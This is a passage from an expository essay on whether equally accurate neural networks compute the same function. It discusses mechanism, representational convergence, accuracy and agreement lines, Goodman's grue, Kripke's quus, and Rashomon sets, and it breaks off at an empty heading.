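This is the quicksort problem in trained networks. Zhong and colleagues could adjust the strength of attention continuously between the two designs, and suggest that some intermediate networks use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Whether the two ends of that range count as one algorithm depends on the level of description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), an analysis of modular multiplication, cites the clock and the pizza as evidence of multiple solutions and also cites the framework that unifies them.

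*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses another procedure, in which it first adds in base 10 and then converts the total to the right cycle, such as 7 days or 12 months. To find the month four months after October, this procedure would compute 10 + 4 = 14 and then convert 14 to 2, for February. It differs from the clock at any level of description that includes the intermediate total, because the clock never represents a number above 58 in the task modulo 59.

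### Two meanings of "mechanism"

So far "mechanism" has meant a network's internal causal organization. Some researchers, including Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), instead use the word for the pattern of input changes that leave a network's performance unaffected. Their *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* treats a picture as the product of separate attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. A network is invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute at random does not increase the network's loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes.

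Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each picture in a standard image collection, with the box's position indicating the correct label. A network trained on these pictures performed much worse when the researchers moved the boxes at random. A network trained without boxes performed equally well wherever the boxes were. By the definition, the two networks have different mechanisms, and the researchers could establish this without examining the networks' internals.

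On this second meaning, networks with different mechanisms always differ in function on a wider domain. If two networks gave the same outputs on the original pictures and on all the altered ones, their losses would be equal on both sets, so they would have the same invariances. Networks with different invariances must therefore disagree on some original or altered picture. They can have "the same function but different mechanisms" only in the sense that they agree on the narrower domain. However, networks can differ in function on the wider domain without differing in mechanism. Two networks that both rely on the background are mechanistically similar, even if they make different mistakes when the background changes.

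Two networks can also be similar under one meaning and different under the other. A perfect clock network and a perfect pizza network both depend on a and on b, so they have the same invariances and are mechanistically similar in Lubana and colleagues' sense, even if their internal organization differs. The same is true of a network that keeps a count of brackets and one that deletes matched pairs, provided both are correct on every string.

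When "mechanism" means internal organization, whether different mechanisms produce different outputs on new inputs is an empirical question. The tally and the deletion procedure always agree, but counting and nesting give different answers on some strings. To find out which case applies to two trained networks, researchers have to work out what each mechanism would do on unfamiliar inputs and then test the prediction.

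## The view that training leads networks to the same solution

Working out the mechanisms of two networks is slow, and it may be unnecessary if trained networks can differ only slightly. On this view, the data, the network's size and its inductive bias together rule out nearly every function that fits the training examples. Two networks that agree on familiar inputs should then agree on most unfamiliar ones, because they have learned much the same function.

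Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) express the optimism behind this view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They think such a theory is possible partly because many models share inductive biases and representations, but they expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. The networks that classify brackets or add modulo 59 are small and do artificial tasks, so a defender of the view can argue that they are poor guides to large networks trained on broad data.

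### A bias towards simple functions

In the bracket task, 2⁵⁶ functions fit the 200 training strings perfectly. In any fixed programming language, fewer than 2²¹ programs are 20 bits or shorter, so at most one in 2³⁵ of these functions (about one in 34 billion) has a program that short. A training procedure that favored short programs would therefore exclude almost all of the functions. But the counting rule and the nesting rule are both easy to state, so even a strong bias toward short programs might not exclude either of them.

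In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions and that this bias grows with network size. Part of the bias comes from deliberate choices such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, but they argue that networks tend towards simple fits even without such a penalty. They therefore expect larger networks to end up in a smaller set of solutions, even though larger networks can represent more of them.

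However, what counts as simple depends on the architecture. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) split the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into two groups and attached an artificial gray picture to each one. A linear rule applied to the gray picture was enough to tell the groups apart. A fully connected network always used the gray picture. Two convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, used it only when its pattern lay along directions to which their architecture was sensitive before training. Otherwise they relied on the photographs, although this required a more complicated rule and gave lower test accuracy.

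The same data can therefore lead two architectures to different rules, which would conflict on any input that paired a gray picture from one group with a photograph from the other. The result is compatible with the weaker claim that networks of one architecture share a bias. A shared bias need not favor the rule people intend. For example, if every network separated stars from moons by position, they would all fail when the objects moved but would still agree with one another.

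### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Going beyond simplicity bias, Huh and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

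They measured convergence by comparing neighbors. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, find the ten others that lie closest to it in a vision model's representation. For its caption, find the ten closest captions in a language model's representation. Then count how many items are on both lists:

mutual nearest-neighbor score = average over items of (number of shared neighbors) / 10

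Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text tended to have higher similarity scores with vision models, up to 0.16. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

Besides simplicity bias, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives two reasons to expect networks to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer solutions. And if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.

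They also proved convergence for an idealized case. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity that it assigns to observations a and b approaches:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If every event in the world produces exactly one distinct picture and one distinct caption, any two pictures occur together as often as their captions do, so the two learners arrive at the same table of similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only observations that lose no information. They also leave open whether 0.16 is a high score or a low one.

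In 2026 several groups challenged the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that each went with the wrong picture, recomputed the best score after each shuffle, and counted only similarity above the level that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded.

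The correction weakened the results for global measures, which compare the similarities among all items at once. For centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most common, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbor score's correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the geometry as a whole.

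Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned the neighbor score. Among only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbors of a picture may not be very similar to it, and two models can share neighbors because there are no better candidates. Among 15 million items, a vision model's nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. As the collection grew, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection, so the two models did share broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models with better results on reasoning tests no longer matched vision models more closely, contrary to the earlier trend.

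Two later papers show that the evidence for global convergence depends on how it is measured. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each representation by the shortest network of connections. More capable models shared more of these links, though not the distances along them, which suggested that convergence was global after all. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calculated that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the new measure mostly detected the same agreement between nearest neighbors as the old one.

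Shi and colleagues also found that the collapse reported by Koepke and colleagues came at least partly from the finer scale of the comparison. They argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend because it applies to the best match over all layers. At a fixed middle or final layer, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. As of October 2026, global convergence is an open question, and the claim that models share coarse neighborhoods is better supported.

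Most of this dispute concerns pairs in which one model takes pictures and the other takes text, so the two could never be equivalent on a domain. Similarity held up much better between models that take the same inputs, which are the pairs that matter here. Koepke and colleagues report neighbor scores between 0.35 and 0.62 for such pairs, even with millions of items. These scores are far above chance, but the models still disagreed about more than a third of the neighbors. The scores compare representations, and whether models with similar representations also produce similar outputs is a separate question.

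Some of the similarity may not come from training at all. *Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 comparison of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. It concludes that training makes representations less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared statistics of language. A defender of the broader view could accept much of this, since that view already holds that architecture and data help narrow the choice of solution. But the result is evidence against the idea that models become similar by learning about the world.

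Philosophical critics object to the hypothesis's claim that representations converge on a model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but points out that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. These objections matter less for functional equivalence, because two networks could produce the same output for every input even if their shared representation was not a model of reality.

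### Accuracy and agreement on a line

More direct evidence comes from outputs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models and tested each on ordinary test data and on data from a different distribution. They plotted the two accuracies against each other after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of datasets the models fell almost exactly on a line:

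Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = slope · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + intercept

One of the new datasets was CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had made by repeating the steps that produced CIFAR-10. For 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in transformed accuracy. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but not off it.

Networks with equal accuracy need not give equal answers, so the discovery of a parallel line for agreement was important. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, took pairs of networks and measured how often both gave the same answer, right or wrong. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The following figures come from their fitted lines for CIFAR-10.1:

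| Rate on ordinary test pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 | Agreement on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 81% |
| 95% | 88% | 89% |
| 99% | 96% | 96% |

The agreement line does not follow from the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues found the agreement line in pairs of networks with different architectures, and even in pairs of poor networks. Other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, often had an agreement line too, but it did not match their accuracy line. This is some of the best evidence that neural networks have something in common in how they generalize.

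The line also predicts how much agreement networks lose. Two networks that disagree on 5% of ordinary pictures would disagree on about 11% of the pictures in CIFAR-10.1, which differs only slightly from the original collection.

### Where the lines fail

Miller and colleagues already knew of exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples, the task is to detect tumors in slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The lines that Baek and colleagues fitted to these data explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement.

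Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new kinds of data can reverse. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starts and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Among the retrained versions of nearly every network, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse on data from the new hospital. The effect was small at first but became obvious when they used a training method that pushes networks to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets.

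Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled the ten groups and kept only the versions with ten passes. The points then formed a vertical line because these versions had nearly equal ordinary accuracy but widely varying accuracy on data from the new hospital.

An inverse relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy elsewhere arises when a cue that helps on the first misleads on the second. If cows usually stand on grass in the training pictures, relying on grass raises accuracy on similar pictures and lowers it on cows at the beach. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a linear classifier, noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also severely reduce accuracy on new data. They observed that the two accuracies can then become inversely related.

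Two papers from 2025 suggest that the lines may depend heavily on the choice of test data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that popular benchmarks leave out the shifts in which spurious cues become harmful. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent groups of examples within standard benchmarks for which the line does not hold.

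Pooling can hide such a group. Suppose a new test set has 900 pictures of animals in their usual surroundings and 100 in unusual ones. Network A gets 90% of the usual pictures and 50% of the unusual ones right, or 860 in all. Network B gets 95% and 30% right, or 885 in all. B does better on the new test set as a whole, as it would on ordinary test data, but much worse on the unusual pictures.

The positive relation is still common on standard benchmarks. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as an expected effect in language models and subtracts it before testing whether success on one unfamiliar test set goes with success on another. Agreement also remains useful for predicting accuracy. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of prediction methods, it achieved rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926 on two shifted datasets. However, ordinary accuracy is no longer considered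 a safe guide under every shift.

### From many networks to one pair

Even a perfect accuracy line would not show that networks give the same outputs. Two networks that are both 88% accurate on new data never disagree if they make the same mistakes, but they disagree on 24% of the data if their mistakes fall on entirely different inputs. Miller and colleagues also found that nearest-neighbor classifiers, which compare each picture with stored examples, fell on the same line as deep networks, so being on the same line is not evidence that two models use the same procedure.

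According to Baek and colleagues, Mania and Sra's proposed explanation of the accuracy line assumes that a less accurate model rarely gets an input right when a more accurate one gets it wrong. If that never happened, two equally accurate models would be right on the same inputs, and with only two classes they would always give the same answer. The spread of results on Camelyon17 shows that networks do not agree this closely under every shift, because a network at 50% accuracy and one at 95% must disagree on at least 45% of the slides.

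The agreement line also narrows the gap, but it gives only the rate at which two networks agree, not the inputs on which they differ. Finding the line requires a sample of the new inputs, though not their correct answers, and anyone with such a sample can run both networks on it and count the disagreements directly. The line cannbe found for kinds of input that nobody has collected, and a line found for one shift may not carry over, because another shift may have a different slope or no line.

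The counting and nesting rules for brackets are an extreme case. A network that learned the counting rule and one that learned the nesting rule would be equally accurate on the training strings, so any trend based on that accuracy would give the same prediction for both. Yet the two networks would disagree on every string left out of training.

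## Goodman's riddle of induction and networks that agree on their training data

Past accuracy gives no reason to choose between two rules that fit all past examples. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about science in general in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In the eighteenth century, David Hume had asked what justifies inferring that unexamined cases will resemble examined ones. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is that unexamined cases could resemble examined ones in many incompatible ways, so people also need a reason to expect one resemblance rather than another.

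### Green and grue

Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men in the room are too. Both inferences have the same form, so something else must explain why only the first is good. Goodman called a hypothesis projectible if people can properly extend it from examined cases to new ones.

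He invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to say which hypotheses are projectible. Choose a future date t, such as January 1, 2030. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines the word as follows:

x is grue = (x is examined before t and is green) or (x is not examined before t and is blue)

A stone can be grue without ever changing color. Every emerald examined so far is green, and because t has not arrived, each is also grue. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But for an emerald first examined in 2031, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue. Other dates and colors give infinitely many more predictions that are equally well supported.

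Goodman answered the obvious objection to "grue", that its definition mentions a date, by showing that this depends on which words are taken as basic. He introduced "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". Nothing in the grammar or semantics of the two languages makes either one more basic.

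Goodman's own answer is that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have based far more predictions on it. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. If neither has better entrenched words, neither is projectible. This describes how people choose between hypotheses, but doesn't guarantee that the next emerald will be green. Goodman thought that nobody could guarantee that, and that people justify rules of inference, even in logic, only by adjusting the rules and their judgments about particular inferences until the two agree.

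### Simplicity in two notations

*Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (Deng and Varzi, 2019) describes Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits, as learning theory's answer to Goodman. But which explanation is simplest depends on the language used to state it and, for a network, on the notation in which it receives its inputs.

Suppose a network has to learn which whole numbers to accept. The training data contain only numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 5 when divided by 6, and the network should accept only those with remainder 0. The rules "accept even numbers" and "accept multiples of 3" both fit every example, but they disagree on all the numbers left out, which are half of all whole numbers.

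| Number | In binary | In base 3 | Even | Multiple of 3 | In training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 110 | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | 111 | 21 | no | no | yes |
| 12 | 1100 | 110 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | 1000 | 22 | yes | no | no |
| 9 | 1001 | 100 | no | yes | no |

In binary, the even numbers end in 0, but checking whether a number is a multiple of 3 requires all its digits. In base 3, the multiples of 3 end in 0, and checking whether a number is even requires all its digits. A network that learned to accept inputs ending in 0 would therefore accept 8 and reject 9 if its developers used binary, and do the opposite if they used base 3. The training data would contain the same numbers and the same right answers in both cases.

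The architecture matters in a similar way. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, convolutional networks used an added gray picture only if its pattern suited their design.

### Training data as examined emeralds

The training examples correspond to the emeralds examined before t, and the rules that fit them equally well, such as counting and nesting for brackets, correspond to green and grue. Inputs of a new kind correspond to the unexamined emeralds. Inductive bias plays the role of entrenchment, because it selects one rule when the examples support several.

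Unlike entrenchment, which for Goodman makes a prediction legitimate, inductive bias only causes a network to learn one rule, which may not be the intended one. Deng and Varzi mention a classifier that seemed to identify criminals from portraits with high accuracy. Critics found that it relied on whether the people were frowning. Frowning was an easy pattern to learn, and for those portraits it gave nearly the same answers as the intended rule.

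Deng and Varzi also point out that a well-established pattern is sometimes the wrong one to continue. If a firm has discriminated against women for twenty years, the simplest summary of its records is that women perform worse. To stop discriminating, the firm needs a system that departs from that pattern from now on, as grue departs from green at time t.

### Features that people cannot see

Entrenchment could be a historical accident. In 1969 the philosopher W. V. Quine gave it a firmer basis in evolution, arguing that people find green things similar because noticing such similarities helped their ancestors survive. Neural networks have no such ancestors, so they might rely on other similarities.

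Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that they may already have done so. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network err. In a famous case, a change too slight for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first suspected that such networks had memorized noise in their training sets. Buckner cites two findings against this by Ilyas and colleagues from 2019. Networks trained only on adversarial pictures classified new natural pictures well. Removing the features that people cannot recognize from the training pictures made networks harder to fool but less accurate on natural pictures.

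The invisible features thus carry information about the labels. Buckner infers that they might be projectible, even though people would never have chosen them, and speculates that features like these help networks predict how proteins fold.

However, grue also predicts perfectly until t. Success on more natural pictures shows that a feature works on the training distribution, but Buckner accepts that the usual checks cannot establish whether the feature belongs to the objects. It could be an artifact, something added by the processing. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a reliable sign of a bright light, but the flare is not in the scene. Similarly, Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a shimmering disturbance of vision, on cycle rides through one German forest. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest, but it came from his migraine and was not a property of the forest.

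Buckner therefore proposes testing whether intervening on a feature changes the thing it predicts, and whether very different learning methods find the same feature. Adversarial examples made for one network often cause others to give the same wrong label, which is some evidence that the features are not peculiar to one network. But networks that share an inductive bias could also share an artifact. To make the comparison informative, researchers would need to know which design choices produce the artifact and vary them.

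### How much the choice of language matters

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, accepts that vocabulary affects which hypothesis is simpler but argues that the effect fades as problems grow. A speaker who has only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once and then use it freely. Similarly, for any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c, the cost of translating between them, such that for every rule h:

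| length of h in language 1 − length of h in language 2 | ≤ c

A rule's length here is the length of the shortest program for it. If one rule is more than 2c bits shorter than another in one language, it is also shorter in the other language.

A rule that assigns yes or no to every string of n bits without any pattern has no description much shorter than a full table, which takes 256 bits for n = 8 and about a billion for n = 30. If c is 1,000 and a rival rule has a 500-bit program, the choice of language could decide which rule has the shorter program at n = 8, but not at n = 30. For this reason, Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect".

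This argument rules out patternless tables, but grue has a pattern. "Apply rule A to inputs of up to 20 symbols and rule B to longer ones" takes little more space to state than A and B themselves, however large n becomes, so growth in length cannot rule out a rival of this kind. Aaronson concedes that the choice of vocabulary could matter for predicting the color of emeralds, but thinks grue fits the world poorly for reasons that have more to do with the world than with language.

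The same essay sets out a theorem that looks like an answer to Hume. Let d be the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner finds a rule in the class that fits this many random examples:

m = (C · d / ε) · ln(1 / (δε))

Here C is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of further examples from the same distribution. So if the class is small enough, a finite number of examples is enough for reliable prediction. But "accept even numbers" and "accept multiples of 3" both satisfy the guarantee, because both are correct on numbers like those in the training data. The theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Aaronson considers this assumption the theory's most serious drawback, since scientists also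 want to predict what happens in situations unlike any they have observed.

### Measuring grue

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, thinks that measures of simplicity such as program length fail because they depend on language. Anyone can define a symbol Ξ so that a whole theory is written as Ξ = 0, and no rival theory can be shorter. Scorzato's solution adds measurement, because people can't choose what their instruments can detect the way they choose their words.

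He assumes that a single direct measurement always yields a value with a convex margin of error, meaning a region that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose someone first examines a green emerald at about midnight as 2030 begins, with a clock accurate to within a minute. In terms of color and time, the result is a single region, green and within a minute of midnight. In terms of grue and time, it is two separate regions, because the stone is grue if the true time was before midnight and bleen if it was after.

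One could object that somebody might build a detector to register grue directly. Scorzato replies that, to report a single region, the detector would have to either include combinations that the colorimeter and clock had excluded, which makes it less accurate, or rely on new physical quantities, which makes the theory longer. He defines a theory's epistemic complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest logically equivalent formulation that keeps every measurement as precise. By this standard, the grue theory is more complex in any language.

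Scorzato admits that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional, which restores some of the freedom he wanted to remove. His proposal is also of little help with networks. A network receives digits with no margin of error, so convexity cannot favor even numbers over multiples of 3. Scorzato also wants to describe which theories scientists accept, and he refuses to argue that simpler theories are more likely to succeed in future, because that would mean answering Hume's problem of induction. But someone about to use a network on unfamiliar inputs needs to know whether it will succeed on them.

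### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about the person who follows a rule. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which *Meaning and Rule-Following*, a set of teaching notes, gives as:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

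If so, the answer should have been 5. Every sum the person has done fits both rules. Goodman's riddle is about which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's is about what makes it true that the person was following one rule rather than the other.

A natural answer is that the person was already disposed to say 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sorts the objections into three problems: finitude, systematic errors and normativity. People can respond to only finitely many sums, because some numbers are too long to take in, so their dispositions do not single out one function on all numbers. Some people also make the same mistake every time, which does not mean they are following a different rule. More generally, a disposition determines what someone will say but not what they ought to say.

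*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies the challenge to language models, with addition as one of its two test tasks. It argues that building in an inductive bias towards the right rule would not give a model a general ability to follow rules or learn new ones. It also points out that, on Kripke's account, other speakers hold a person to a rule by continuing to correct mistakes, whereas a model is tested only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), which also starts from quus, notes that a network trained on lists of up to 20 items can be expected to fail at some length up to 20,000.

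### What the weights settle

For networks, part of Kripke's question has a straightforward answer, because the weights fix the output even for inputs nobody has tried, or fix the probabilities if a language model picks its words at random. A developer who wonders whether a network computes plus or quus can enter 68 and 57 today. With emeralds, by contrast, past observations do not determine the color of the next one, and gemologists have to wait until t to check.

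The finitude problem also becomes much less serious. A network that only accepts numbers up to 999 computes a definite function on those numbers. It has no output for larger ones, and nothing about it makes "it computes plus" true or false beyond that limit.

A small ReLU network can compute quus for whole numbers from 0 to 999:

e = max(0, x − 56) + max(0, y − 56)

output = max(0, x + y − 2000e) + 5 · (e − max(0, e − 1))

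If both numbers are below 57, e is 0 and the output is x + y. Otherwise e is at least 1, which makes the first term 0 and the second term 5. Replacing the weights 2000 and 5 with 0 turns the network into an ordinary adder. The two networks agree on the 57² = 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57, and disagree on the other 996,751.

The weights explain why the quus network answers 5 to 68 + 57, but whether 5 is a mistake depends on which function the developers wanted. If they supplied only the 3,249 pairs, their data did not specify that function. Adding the example 68 + 57 = 125 would rule out quus but not a variant whose exception starts at 69. Only data covering the whole domain would rule out every alternative, and for most domains no one could collect that much. Goodman's riddle applies fully here because the question is which function the examples support, not what the network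 does.

The riddle also arises when a researcher describes a network by a summary such as "this network adds its inputs" instead of by its weights. Tests on familiar inputs could confirm that summary for the quus network every time. On all 3,249 pairs e is 0, so errors on those pairs would never have led training to adjust the weights that produce the exception. An interchange intervention that copied e from one familiar run into another would replace 0 with 0 and change nothing. "It adds" and "it adds numbers below 57" would both pass these tests, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the observations of emeralds.

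Unlike the gemologist, the researcher can read the weights, and in a network this small the number 56 is an obvious clue, but in a network with billions of weights, the conditions for an exception may be spread over many units that are inactive on every familiar input. Copying e from a run on 57 + 3 into a run on 10 + 20 would change the answer from 30 to 5 and expose the exception, but a researcher who already believed the summary would have no particular reason to try 57.

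## How often equally accurate networks disagree within the training domain

Equally accurate networks can disagree on familiar inputs as well as on the new kinds of input that Goodman's riddle concerns. Two classifiers with 5% error each can disagree on 0% to 10% of inputs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If there are only two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of inputs if their errors are independent.

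A single pair can reach 10%, but the average pair in a large collection cannot. Only 20 classifiers can each be wrong on a separate 5% of the inputs, so any others must share mistakes with them. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derived the exact limit for K models with two possible answers:

average disagreement ≤ 2 · [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)]

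Here μ is the average number of models that are wrong on an input, and δ is the fractional part of μ. For 100 models with 5% error each, μ is 5 and the limit is 9.6%.

### Training the same network twice

Real networks disagree less than they would if their errors were independent. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same pictures but with different random starting weights or a different order of examples. The two networks disagreed about as often as either one was wrong. The error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so two networks with 5% error would disagree on about 4% to 5% of inputs. In a task with two possible answers, 5% error and 5% disagreement would mean that the networks share half of their mistakes, compared with one in twenty if their errors were independent.

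Jiang and colleagues proved that two training runs disagree as often as a single run is wrong, on average, if the runs taken together are well calibrated. Suppose that for some group of pictures 90% of runs answer "cat" and 10% answer "dog". The runs are calibrated if 90% of those pictures show cats and the rest show dogs. Two random runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and a random run is wrong equally often. The proof does not explain why networks should be calibrated. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) examined a wider range of networks, including some that still made errors on their training data, and found that the equality did not always hold.

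For networks that output numbers, disagreement is tied to how much averaging would help. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity:

D = 2 · (E₁ + E₂ − 2Ē)

D is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs, E₁ and E₂ are their mean squared errors, and Ē is the error of their average. The two networks' outputs can therefore differ a lot only if their average is much more accurate than either network. The average of two networks with n units is a network with 2n units. If doubling the size would barely reduce the lowest possible error, any two networks with n units whose errors are close to the lowest possible for that size must give similar outputs, however different their weights are. This is good support for the view that training leads networks to the same solution. However, it assumes that training finds a nearly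 optimal network, and it limits only the average difference over the training distribution.

### Rashomon sets

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Breiman was concerned that when models fit the data equally well but explain it differently, the fit gives no reason to believe one explanation over another. In 2019 Fisher, Rudin and Dominici defined the Rashomon set as all models of a given class whose loss is within a margin ε of the best model's.

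Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned from explanations to answers. They took a reference model h₀ and collected every model whose error is at most ε higher. A task has predictive multiplicity if some of these models give conflicting answers. They proposed two measures:

ambiguity = share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with h₀

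discrepancy = largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with h₀

Their example has 100 cases, described by two features that are each 0 or 1. No linear classifier gets more than 75 of them right, but four classifiers reach 75 in different ways:

| Features | Cases | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | 25 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
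| 1, 0 | 25 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 25 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Any two of the four disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because every case has a dissenter.

Discrepancy is at most ε plus twice the error of h₀, since two models can only disagree where at least one is wrong. If h₀ has 5% error and ε is 1%, the limit is 11%. This limit doesn't apply to ambiguity, because a different model may disagree with h₀ on each case.

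Marx and colleagues computed both measures exactly for linear classifiers on the COMPAS dataset, which records whether defendants reoffended. One classifier that was 1% less accurate than the best disagreed with it on over 17% of people, and for 44% of people, at least one classifier within that 1% margin disagreed with the best.

### Sampling a set that nobody can list

For some simple classes of model, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) uses a complete list of about two million decision trees. A network's weights vary continuously, so its Rashomon set normally has infinitely many members. Counting only the separate low points of the loss doesn't make listing much easier, because their number grows exponentially with the number of weights.

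Researchers therefore sample the set. *ElliCE* (2026) describes three ways to do so:

- Retrain the network from different random starts and keep the versions whose loss is within the margin.
- Add random noise to the weights of a trained network, known as dropout noise, and reduce the noise whenever the loss goes over the margin.
- Adjust the weights step by step in a harmful direction, and stop just before the loss goes over the margin.

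Dropout takes much less computation than the other two methods, according to *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026). But each method finds only part of the set, and the models it misses might disagree on more cases, so the ambiguity of a sample is a lower bound on the ambiguity of the whole set. The bound was close in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, where a small but varied sample of models gave nearly the same ambiguity as the two million trees, but nobody can make that check for a large network.

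### How much disagreement researchers have found

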